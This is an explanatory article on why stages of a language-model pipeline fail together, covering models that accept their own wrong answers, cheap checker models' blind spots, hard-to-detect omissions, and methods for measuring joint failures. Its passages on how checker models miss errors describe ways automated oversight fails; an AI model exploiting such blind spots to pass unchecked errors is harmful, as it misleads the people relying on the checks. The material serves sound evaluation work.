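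A more lenient rule, such as EVE's requirement that half of the replies support an entry, rejects fewer correct answers but lets more errors through. Sending rejected outputs to a person avoids losing correct answers but takes that person's time.

### Do models accept their own errors more readily?

The same model often does both the extraction and the checking. Han cites a study by Tsui (2025) of 14 open models, which on average missed 64.5% of the errors when checking their own output but caught the same errors when they came from outside. The models could evidently recognise these errors, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why they missed them.

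This result suggests starting the checking stage in a fresh conversation and presenting the extracted note as outside text. That may help, but *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found models favoring their own errors even in fresh conversations that didn't reveal who wrote the answer.

Six small open models each answered questions about medical images, such as where an abnormality lies. All six then judged every wrong answer, which produced 122,364 judgements. When models checked their own work in the ordinary way, they accepted 71% of their wrong answers on average.

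A model might accept many of its own wrong answers only because it is lenient, or because those answers would convince any model. After Jin and colleagues adjusted statistically for both, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. For example, if a model accepted 60% of comparable errors from other models, it would accept about 78% of its own at the low end of this range and 93% at the high end.

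Part of this is a general preference for a model's own answers, right or wrong. In a balanced set of 1,200 answers, the preference averaged 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong answers (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). The difference ranged from 26 points stronger for Gemma 4 to 7 points weaker for Phi-4, so the average may not apply to any particular model.

A model can show this preference without recognising its own writing. It may check an answer by solving the problem again, and it will accept an answer that it would give a second time. Another experiment supports this explanation. The models answered the same questions again without seeing their first answers. Of 1,503 wrong first answers, 8% became right, 76% repeated the same error or gave a compatible one, and 16% were wrong in another way or unclear.

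The models had about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the images were difficult. In a smaller comparison, false-accept rates were 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on general ones. A larger model reading a typed report would probably accept far fewer errors, though it might still be more likely to accept its own.

### Cheap checkers and convincing errors

Companies sometimes save money by having a cheap model answer every question and a second model check the answers. If the checker rejects an answer, the question goes to an expensive model. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured how many errors such a check lets through. They used mathematics problems with known answers, which the checker didn't see. They use "blind spot" for the whole false-accept rate, including errors the checker might catch on another attempt.

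When GPT-4o-mini checked answers to school word problems, its false-accept rate rose from 12% for answers from a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 55% for answers from one with 14 billion. The rates for the three largest models, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, were too close to rank.

Rajput and colleagues conclude that stronger models make subtler errors, but the difficulty of the problems could produce the same pattern. The stronger model solves the easy problems, so its remaining errors are on hard ones, which the checker, GPT-4o-mini, may also be unable to solve. A researcher could separate the explanations by showing the checker wrong answers from the stronger and weaker models to the same problems. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, as they could on the exam leaderboards.

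A higher false-accept rate doesn't necessarily mean that more errors get through, because the model may make fewer errors to begin with. Suppose a weak model gets 50% of problems wrong and the checker accepts 12% of those errors, while a strong model gets 10% wrong and the checker accepts 55% of those. Undetected errors then make up 6.0% of the weak model's answers and 5.5% of the strong model's.

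Better checkers caught more errors. On harder problems answered by a model with 7 billion parameters, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini accepted between 5% and 9%. GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers, although only 39% were wrong, which implies that it also rejected about 15% of the right ones.

Rajput and colleagues say the stronger checker uses up the savings expected from the cheap model. Most of that cost comes from the cheap model's errors, though, because even a perfect checker would have rejected 39% of its answers.

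They also tried to improve the cheap model by training it on corrected versions of its rejected answers, but this made the model worse. During one of these training runs, the checker's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. A checker can't count errors it accepts, so a low rejection rate is not evidence that a pipeline is working well.

### Missing information is harder to detect

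The chance of catching an error also depends on its type. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues planted errors in step-by-step explanations of moral judgements about pictures by leaving out a necessary step, introducing a contradiction or inventing a detail. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, looked for the errors, and 800 people each judged one explanation.

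| Planted error | Models that caught it (range across six) | People who caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 30–68% | 39% |
| Invented detail | 50–88% | 66% |
| Contradiction | 70–94% | 69% |

A checker can notice a contradiction by comparing two statements, but to notice an omission, it has to work out what should have been there.

Park and colleagues also repeated the check five times on 50 explanations of each type. The checker caught every contradiction every time. It caught omissions in 28.4% of calls. Five independent calls at that rate would have caught about 81% of omissions at least once, but the five repeated calls caught only 42%.

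The checker seems unable to detect the remaining 58%, but five calls are too few to be sure. If it had a 5% chance of noticing an omission on each call, it would still miss that omission on all five calls 77% of the time.

Detection of omissions depends heavily on the prompt. A general question about errors caught 31% of omissions, while a prompt that described the types of error caught 79%. Both raised false alarms on 20% of sound explanations. A prompt aimed at omissions caught 90% but raised false alarms on half of the sound explanations. The choice of prompt hardly affected detection of contradictions and invented details.

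A blind spot can therefore depend on both the model and the prompt, and rewording the question may remove much of it. Park and colleagues say in one place that their main results came from the general question and in another that they came from the list of error types, so it's unclear how much a better prompt would improve on the figures in the table.

If the agency asks only "Is this line correct?", it may miss a summary that leaves out the patients' ages. It could get a better check by asking whether the line gives the dose, the comparison group and the kind of patient, and whether each matches the report. It would also have to test how often this check flags correct lines. At a false-alarm rate of 50%, the check would flag about 85 of the 171 correct lines that reach it.

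### Another model

Suppose the extraction stage reported 25 mg for the trial that used 2.5 mg, and the checking stage accepted it. A remedy works only if it removes whatever makes the two stages fail together.

If the cause is a quirk of one model, a checker from another family may catch the error. For two different checkers, the share of wrong outputs that pass both is

(mean of α₁) × (mean of α₂) + covariance of α₁ and α₂

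In Han's example, one checker used twice lets through 77 of 500 errors. Two checkers with the same average miss rate but unrelated weaknesses would let through 45. They would let through even fewer if each was good at catching what the other missed.

Jin and colleagues found that all six of their models accepted other models' errors less readily than their own, which is direct evidence for switching models. But different models still share many errors, especially if both default to the usual dose. Rajput and colleagues used an Alibaba model to answer and OpenAI models to check, and the number of errors that got through still depended heavily on which OpenAI model did the checking.

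Rajput and colleagues also simulated a panel of four checkers that rejected an answer if any one of them objected. The panel used four calls per item and reduced the error rate of the final answers from 25% to 14%. They gave the simulated checkers independent blind spots, which real models from different companies may not have.

### The source and a narrower question

A checker given only the extracted note cannot detect that the figure in the report was 2.5 mg. Giving it access to the source removes this cause of inherited errors, much as re-grounding does for stages that continue the work.

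Jin and colleagues found, however, that their checkers accepted most wrong answers even though they always had the correct image. Marking the relevant region lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7.6 points and of right answers by 6.4, so it made the checkers more cautious but not clearly better at telling the two apart. Cropping the image to that region lowered acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones, although the difference could be due to chance.

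A narrower question worked better. In their method, MirageCheck, the model first answers again without seeing the original answer, then turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question about the image. A fresh call answers that question without seeing either earlier answer, and a final step decides which of them the new observation supports. For the agency, the neutral question might be "Which characters appear in the dose column?"

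MirageCheck reduced false acceptance considerably but was still a poor checker. It accepted 40% of wrong answers on average, compared with 59% for the best alternative. The reported averages imply that it also accepted only about 62% of right answers. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its success rates on right and wrong answers, was 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### A required quotation

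A developer can also require the checker to copy the passage that supports its verdict, then use a program to confirm that the passage appears word for word in the source. This rules out invented evidence, because exact matching doesn't depend on expectations about doses. A human reviewer can also read the copied sentence instead of the whole report.

The checker could still quote the wrong passage, such as a sentence about the dose in an earlier trial. Quoting the source also won't show that software had already misread a scan as "25 mg", or that the summary left out information it should have included.

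None of the experiments described here tests this requirement directly. In the closest one, Jin and colleagues gave checkers a true fact about where a marked region lay in an image. The checkers gave a correct verdict in 57% of attempts when the fact settled the question, 48% with no added fact, and 44% with a true but irrelevant fact. Relevant evidence helped, but it came from human annotations. A checker that has to find its own quotation may choose an irrelevant one.

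### Deterministic tests

A *deterministic test* is a program that always gives the same result for the same input. One test could check that the drug's advantage over the placebo equals the difference between the two reported changes. Another could reject a dose if its number doesn't appear in the report. Such tests don't favour typical answers unless a developer builds in that preference, for example by rejecting any dose outside the usual range.

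Repeating a deterministic test adds nothing, because it either always catches a given error or always misses it. Its value therefore depends on which errors it covers. The programs that Ron and colleagues studied, for example, still failed together after passing 200 tests. A test can also share a fault with the data, as when a conversion error inflates every amount but the total still matches their sum.

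Chen and Fleming use a program to ensure completeness in another way. Once EVE has a list of parts, a loop generates every combination that a safety engineer should consider for those parts. The loop produced an average of 111 cases per patent, compared with four when a model wrote the cases freely. Because the loop works from that list, it leaves out every combination involving a part that the earlier searches missed.

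### A human sample

People may avoid errors that models share, especially if they read the source before they see the model's answer. But in the experiment by Park and colleagues, people had the same difficulty with omissions as models did. They also caught fewer errors of all kinds when the explanation sounded confident (40.5%) than when its wording was neutral (47.0%).

People may also check reasoning less carefully when they agree with its conclusion. Participants noticed 31% of omissions when the final judgement matched the benchmark's label and 48% when it didn't. But false alarms on sound explanations also rose, from 4% to 27%, so some of that difference may come from people who reported an error only because they disliked the conclusion.

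Reviewing a random sample corrects few errors directly. If ten of the agency's 200 final lines are wrong, a person who checks 20 lines will find one error on average. Similarly, in a simulation by Rajput and colleagues, auditing 40% of items and training the answering model on the results lowered the final error rate only from 25% to 22%, because most of the audited items were ones the checker already handled well.

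The agency could find more errors by sampling lines where they are likely, such as those with an unusual dose or a poor scan. The sample should include lines that the checking stage accepted, because a person who reviews only rejected lines will never see the errors the checker cannot detect.

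## How can the size of the effect be measured in a given pipeline?

To measure the effect, the agency has to run its stages on the same labelled reports and count how often they fail together. This count shows how far the stages are from failing independently. The agency then has to change one thing at a time to see how many joint failures come from each of three causes, which have different remedies: hard reports, errors that one stage passes to the next, and a shared prior.

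The agency's 200 reports would give it few joint failures to study. Suppose it adds 800 similar reports from earlier reviews, for 1,000 in all.

### Label every stage on the same reports

People should read each report and write the gold label before they see any model's output. They should then mark every stage's output as right or wrong and record what each wrong answer was, so that they can calculate the same-wrong-answer rate. Later stages need a second mark for whether the output follows from the input, because a summary may faithfully repeat a wrong dose that an earlier stage introduced.

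Say extraction gets 100 of the 1,000 reports wrong, and 100 lines are wrong after checking. To keep the example simple, assume that summarising and merging add no errors.

| | Final line right | Final line wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction right | 855 | 45 |
| Extraction wrong | 45 | 55 |

If the failures were unrelated, about 10 reports would be wrong at both stages (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1), and the count would rarely exceed 17 by chance. The agency finds 55, which gives a phi of 0.5. For a chain, it would also compare the share of reports that were right at every stage with the product of the stages' success rates.

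Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, used a program that applies the tax rules to produce a gold label for every step of a value added tax pipeline. Claude Haiku 4.5 worked through 40 invented sales five times each. Each sale required five decisions, such as which country's rules applied and whether the customer had to account for the tax instead of the seller. When a separate worker handled each decision, 77.0% of the 200 runs ended with the right answer.

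Santos defines the product rule as a baseline but reports neither the accuracy of each decision nor the product of those accuracies. The paper counts only the earliest wrong decision in each failed run. Six runs first went wrong at the choice of country, one at the tax rate and 39 at the last decision, about who owes the tax. These counts imply success rates of 194/200, 193/194 and 154/193, which multiply to 77.0%. Each rate covers only the runs in which every earlier decision was right, so by the chain rule the product would match the observed accuracy however the failures were related.

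Assuming that runs with a right final answer had no wrong steps, the counts put the product rule's prediction between 69.6% and 77.7%, depending on how many runs that failed early also got later decisions wrong. The rule was therefore at most 0.7 points too high or 7.4 points too low. One decision caused most of the failures, so correlation could not have had much effect. Santos also released tables of which decisions failed together, so a reader could calculate the exact figure.

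The agency has to count successful reports as well as failures. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model half a puzzle each and had them solve it by exchanging messages. Another model judged whether each conversation included four useful steps, such as asking the partner for a missing fact or combining the two halves before answering. At least two of the four were missing in 67% of failed runs. The paper's tables of how often problems occurred together cover only failed runs, so they can't be used to test whether the problems are independent.

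Measuring correlation only on failed runs can be misleading. If two stages fail independently on 100 of 1,000 reports each, and any failure makes the final line wrong, 190 lines are wrong and both stages failed on 10 of them. Phi calculated from those 190 lines alone is −0.90, which wrongly suggests that the stages tend to fail on different reports.

Overlap figures can also be high simply because both problems are common. Overlap is the number of runs with both problems divided by the number with either. In the failed runs, it was 0.67 for not combining the halves and not rechecking the answer. Two unrelated problems would have the same overlap if each occurred in 80% of failed runs. If each occurred in 55%, the average rate for the four problems, their overlap would be 0.38.

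When Sun and colleagues asked models to follow all four steps, the models recovered 27% of the accuracy they had lost by having to cooperate on spatial puzzles. Without the instruction to recheck, they recovered 2%. Rechecking therefore seems to have an effect of its own, even though models that failed to recheck had usually also failed to combine the halves.

### Replace what a stage receives

A high count of joint failures doesn't show that one stage's error caused the other's. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (Mishra, 2026) describes CHARM, a system meant to catch errors as they spread through a pipeline. To estimate the probability that an error will spread, CHARM measures how often an error at one stage is followed by an error at the next. Mishra acknowledges that this "treats co-occurrence of errors at adjacent stages as evidence of propagation". If the same items are hard for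 both stages, the second might fail on 55% of the items the first got wrong even if it never received the first stage's output, and CHARM would still record a 55% chance of spreading.

For a stage that sees only the previous stage's output, the agency can replace that output with a correct version and count the errors again. If the summarising stage gets 145 reports wrong in the pipeline but 50 wrong when given correct notes, 95 of its errors came from mistakes in the notes.

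The correct notes should differ from the real ones as little as possible. If people write complete new notes, they also fill in omissions and tidy the format, so the test no longer isolates the effect of the wrong values. The agency could use two versions, one that corrects only the wrong value in the extraction stage's note and one that a person writes in full. If the summarising stage does better with the full note, the real notes were missing something it needed. Unlike re-grounding, this test doesn't let the stage start again from the report.

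A gold note can also omit something that the real notes happen to include. In an early version of the tax experiment, the last worker needed the sale amounts, but its input included them only when an earlier worker happened to repeat them. Gold records with just the required fields would have made that worker fail more often than the pipeline's own records did. Santos found the fault and reran the main experiment.

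A checking stage needs a different comparison, because a check that receives a correct line only has to leave it alone. The agency should run the check without a line and have it write one from the report. Suppose it again gets 100 reports wrong, including 30 that extraction also got wrong. When it was given extraction's wrong lines, it failed on 55 of the reports that extraction got wrong, so seeing those lines accounts for 25 of the joint failures. But seeing the correct lines reduces the check's errors from 70 to 45 on the 900 reports that extraction got right.

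Models can give different answers to the same input, so the agency should run both versions several times. Otherwise it may mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the line.

### Shuffle failures among similar reports

Even when the check doesn't see extraction's output, both stages fail on 30 reports, three times as many as expected by chance. This may be partly because some reports are hard for both stages. To estimate how much of the excess this explains, the agency can group reports of similar difficulty and shuffle each stage's failures within each group. This keeps each stage's error rate in each group but removes any other link between the stages.

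| | Reports | Extraction errors | Check errors | Average joint failures after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor scans | 200 | 60 | 60 | 18 |
| Clear pages | 800 | 40 | 40 | 2 |

Shuffling gives 20 joint failures on average, and fewer than one shuffle in a hundred would give 30 or more. The agency can now attribute 10 of the full pipeline's 55 joint failures to chance, another 10 to poor scans, and 25 to extraction's wrong lines. The remaining 10 have some other cause, possibly a shared prior.

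Kohli applied this test to the nine-judge panel, sorting the items into three groups by how much humans disagreed on them. The average phi fell from 0.391 to 0.060, and none of the 10,000 shuffles reached the original 0.391.

The result depends on the choice of groups. Broad groups, such as those three, don't account for all the shared difficulty, so the remaining dependence looks too large. Groups based on how often other models fail can make the dependence look too small. For example, if every model assumes the usual dose, a report with an unusual dose would count as hard, and the shared prior would be counted as difficulty in the shuffling. The agency should use features it can record before running any model, such as the quality of the scan or whether the dose appears in a table.

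### Ask for the answer without the report

The agency can record the prior by asking the model the question perhaps 20 times, with the drug's name but without the report, and counting how often it gives each dose. It should then look only at errors on atypical reports, because on an ordinary report the prior's most common dose is the correct one, so an error can't move toward it.

Suppose 60 of extraction's 100 errors are on atypical reports, and 30 of those give the model's default dose for the drug. Some would match by chance, since doses such as 10 mg and 25 mg are common. The agency can estimate how many by comparing each of the 60 wrong doses with the model's default for a different drug that comes in similar strengths. If six match, about 24 more errors gave the default dose than would be expected by chance.

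The agency can rule out other differences between typical and atypical reports by making two copies of one report, one with the usual dose and one with an unusual dose. It has to change every mention of the dose, including those in tables, or the text will contradict itself. It also helps to start from a report whose real dose is neither of the two, so that both copies have been edited.

The only informative pairs are those in which one copy causes an error and the other doesn't. Suppose extraction fails only on the unusual copy in 14 pairs and only on the usual copy in four. If the dose had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3% of the time. The agency should then run the check on the same copies, again without extraction's line. If the two stages fail together more often on the unusual copies, the unusual dose is causing some of the joint failures.

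### Plant natural and random errors

Researchers often test checks by planting errors, which saves them from finding real ones, but a check may catch planted errors more easily than the pipeline's own. The agency can test for this by collecting wrong lines that extraction wrote, making an artificial error of the same size for each report, and comparing how often the check catches each kind. For example, if extraction turned 2.5 mg into 25 mg, the artificial error could be 0.25 mg, which is also wrong by a factor of ten.

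The check is given each wrong line separately, with the same report, so the difficulty of the report can't explain any difference in how often the two kinds of error get through. If 55 of 100 natural errors get through but only 20 of 100 artificial ones do, a test with artificial errors would underestimate the rate for natural errors by almost two-thirds. A shared prior would produce this pattern, because the natural errors would tend to be more plausible under that prior than the artificial ones.

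Mishra tested CHARM mainly on 1,500 runs with planted errors. In some, GPT-4o wrote a false document to replace the one the pipeline had retrieved. In others, Mishra removed words such as "possibly" to make a doubtful claim look certain. CHARM detected 89.4% of the errors no more than one stage after they appeared. For 200 of the runs, Mishra also confirmed that the planted error had a detectable effect, which leaves out errors with no detectable effect, the ones that matter most here. The detection rate could be much lower for errors that arise naturally in a pipeline.

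Santos planted wrong decisions in the correct format. With five separate workers, accuracy fell from 77% to 31%. In the versions where a program coordinated one or more workers, later retries replaced the planted decision in about 78% of runs, but only 31% to 41% of the final answers were right, because some replacements were also wrong and other workers had already used the planted decision. The agency should therefore count wrong final lines, not how often the planted decision is replaced.

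The agency also has to plant an error before the next stage runs. In a version without the coordinating program, one model wrote all five decisions, and Santos changed one of them after the model had finished. Accuracy fell only to 56%, but the planted error could not have influenced the other decisions.

### Change the model at one stage

To test whether the last 10 joint failures come from the particular model used, the agency can replace the checking model with one from another family and keep everything else the same. It also has to account for any difference in accuracy between the two checking models, since a more accurate one will have fewer joint failures with the extraction step even if phi doesn't change.

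The original check, run without seeing extraction's lines, made 100 errors, 30 of them joint, for a phi of 0.22. Suppose the new model makes 80 errors, 20 of them joint, for a phi of 0.15. At the old phi, a model with 80 errors would have had about 26 joint failures. Better accuracy therefore accounts for about four of the 10 joint failures that disappeared, and lower correlation for about six.

The agency should also run the original model a second time, because some errors will change between runs even when the model stays the same. It should then test the new model with the extraction step's lines visible, as in the real pipeline, because a model that shares few errors when it works alone may still accept a wrong line when it sees one.

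A check can use a model with a different name and still not be independent. Mishra describes one of CHARM's checks as "genuinely independent" because it uses GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o, receives a different prompt and consults a separate copy of Wikipedia. Kohli measured a phi of 0.44 between the errors of those two models on the MNLI sentence pairs. The different prompt and source may reduce the correlation, but Mishra changed the model, prompt and source together, so the check's success rate doesn't show how much each contributed.

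### Repeat the check on the same errors

If the agency plans to run the same check several times, it needs to know how strongly the verdicts are correlated. Under Han's model of repeated checks, two verdicts on each wrong output are enough to estimate this:

correlation = [share accepted both times − (average share accepted)²] / [average share accepted × (1 − average share accepted)]

For instance, the agency could run the check twice on 100 wrong lines. Suppose it accepts 55 each time, including 45 that it accepts both times. If the verdicts were independent, it would accept about 30 lines twice. The correlation is (0.45 − 0.3025) / 0.2475, or 0.60, and a wrong line that passes the first check has an 82% chance of passing the second.

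Han argues that the wrong outputs have to come from the pipeline itself, because a check that catches other errors well may still miss the pipeline's. The model's answers also need some randomness, because without it the second verdict would almost always repeat the first, and the correlation would be close to 1 regardless of the check's weaknesses.

In a simulation with 4,000 wrong outputs and a true correlation of 0.30, two verdicts per output gave an estimate of 0.27, and three or more gave almost exactly the right value. Two verdicts per output are not enough to identify blind spots. Han compared a simulated check that always accepts a particular 10% of errors with one that accepts those same errors 97% of the time. After five verdicts the two checks looked almost the same, because an error with a 97% chance of passing each time passes all five 86% of the time. Han could tell the checks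 apart after 50 verdicts, because such an error passes all 50 only 22% of the time.

Han knew of no measurement of this correlation for a real model and the check applied to its errors. The closest evidence comes from Park and colleagues, who repeatedly ran a check for omissions. If the check's miss rates follow the beta distribution that Han uses, their results imply a correlation of about 0.7. This is a rough estimate from a small sample of planted errors, but it is more than twice the value in Han's main example.

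The agency can also test its estimate. It can use the first few verdicts to predict how many errors will remain after, say, eight checks, then run the rest of the checks and compare the prediction with the result.

### Errors in the gold labels

Wrong gold labels can make independent stages look correlated. If two stages each fail independently on 100 of 1,000 reports, they should fail together on about 10. If the gold label is wrong on 20 other reports that both stages answered correctly, both stages are marked wrong on all 20. The agency then counts 30 joint failures and calculates a phi of 0.15 instead of 0.

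Mistakes in marking the outputs can instead make the correlation look weaker. If people mark each stage separately and get 2% of the marks wrong at random, a true phi of 0.5 appears as about 0.40.

Using a language model as the labeller can make the measured correlation too low or too high. In the example with 55 joint failures, suppose the labeller makes the same mistake as both stages on 25 reports. Those errors count as correct answers, which leaves 30 joint failures and a phi of 0.35. If the labeller also gives a wrong label to 20 reports that both stages got right, the count rises to 50 and phi to 0.48. That is close to the true 0.5, but 20 of the 50 joint failures aren't real, and the count omits the 25 real ones that every model gets wrong.

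For this reason, Kohli avoided a newer version of RewardBench. GPT-4o and Claude had helped set some of its gold labels, and the panel included models from the same families.

Comparing a model's labels with people's labels gives some idea of the risk. Sun and colleagues had four experts label 100 of the conversations and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between the model and the majority of the experts ranged from 0.51 to 0.73 across the four steps. The experts also disagreed with one another, so intermediate outputs can be hard even for people to label. They disagreed most about whether the models had made up facts, where a similar measure of agreement among several people was only 0.40.

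If the agency can't label everything twice, it should start by rechecking the reports on which every stage failed, because some of their labels may be wrong. In Bradley's study, most of the exam questions on which nearly every model gave the same "wrong" answer had faulty labels. But rechecking only those reports can only lower the count of joint failures, so the agency should also recheck a random sample of the others, including reports that every stage seemed to get right.

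### How many reports are enough?

In the example, the 95% confidence interval for a phi of 0.5 runs from about 0.41 to 0.59 with 1,000 reports. With only its own 200 reports, the agency would expect two joint failures by chance but find about 11, and the interval would widen to about 0.30 to 0.70. The smaller sample would be enough to reject independence but not to estimate the strength of the correlation precisely.

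Rare failures need larger samples. The number of reports needed to estimate a rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

To measure a joint failure rate of 1% with a margin of half a percentage point, the agency needs about 1,500 reports. Narrowing the margin to a tenth of a point would take about 38,000. With only 200 reports, the margin is 1.4 points, larger than the rate itself. Even if the agency found no joint failures in 200 reports, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%.

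Comparing two versions on the same reports takes less work than estimating each rate separately, because reports on which both versions succeed or both fail don't affect the difference between them. If the new checking model fixes 15 joint failures and introduces five, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The test uses only those 20 reports, but the agency has to label many more to find them.

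Repeated runs of the same report are not independent of one another. For the tax pipeline with two workers, Santos reports an accuracy of 83.0% over 200 runs, with a confidence interval from 75% to 91% that allows for the repeats. If all 200 runs had been on different, unrelated sales, the interval would have been about five points either way instead of eight. The 200 runs therefore gave about as much information as 85 independent ones. Facts from the same report are not independent either, since one poor scan can cause errors in all of them.

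The agency can't use a value of phi from these studies to plan its sample, because none of them measured a pipeline that extracts findings from documents and summarises them. Santos tested tax decisions, Sun and colleagues tested puzzles, and Mishra tested questions that take several searches to answer. A small pilot on the agency's own reports would be a better guide, and 200 labelled reports are enough.
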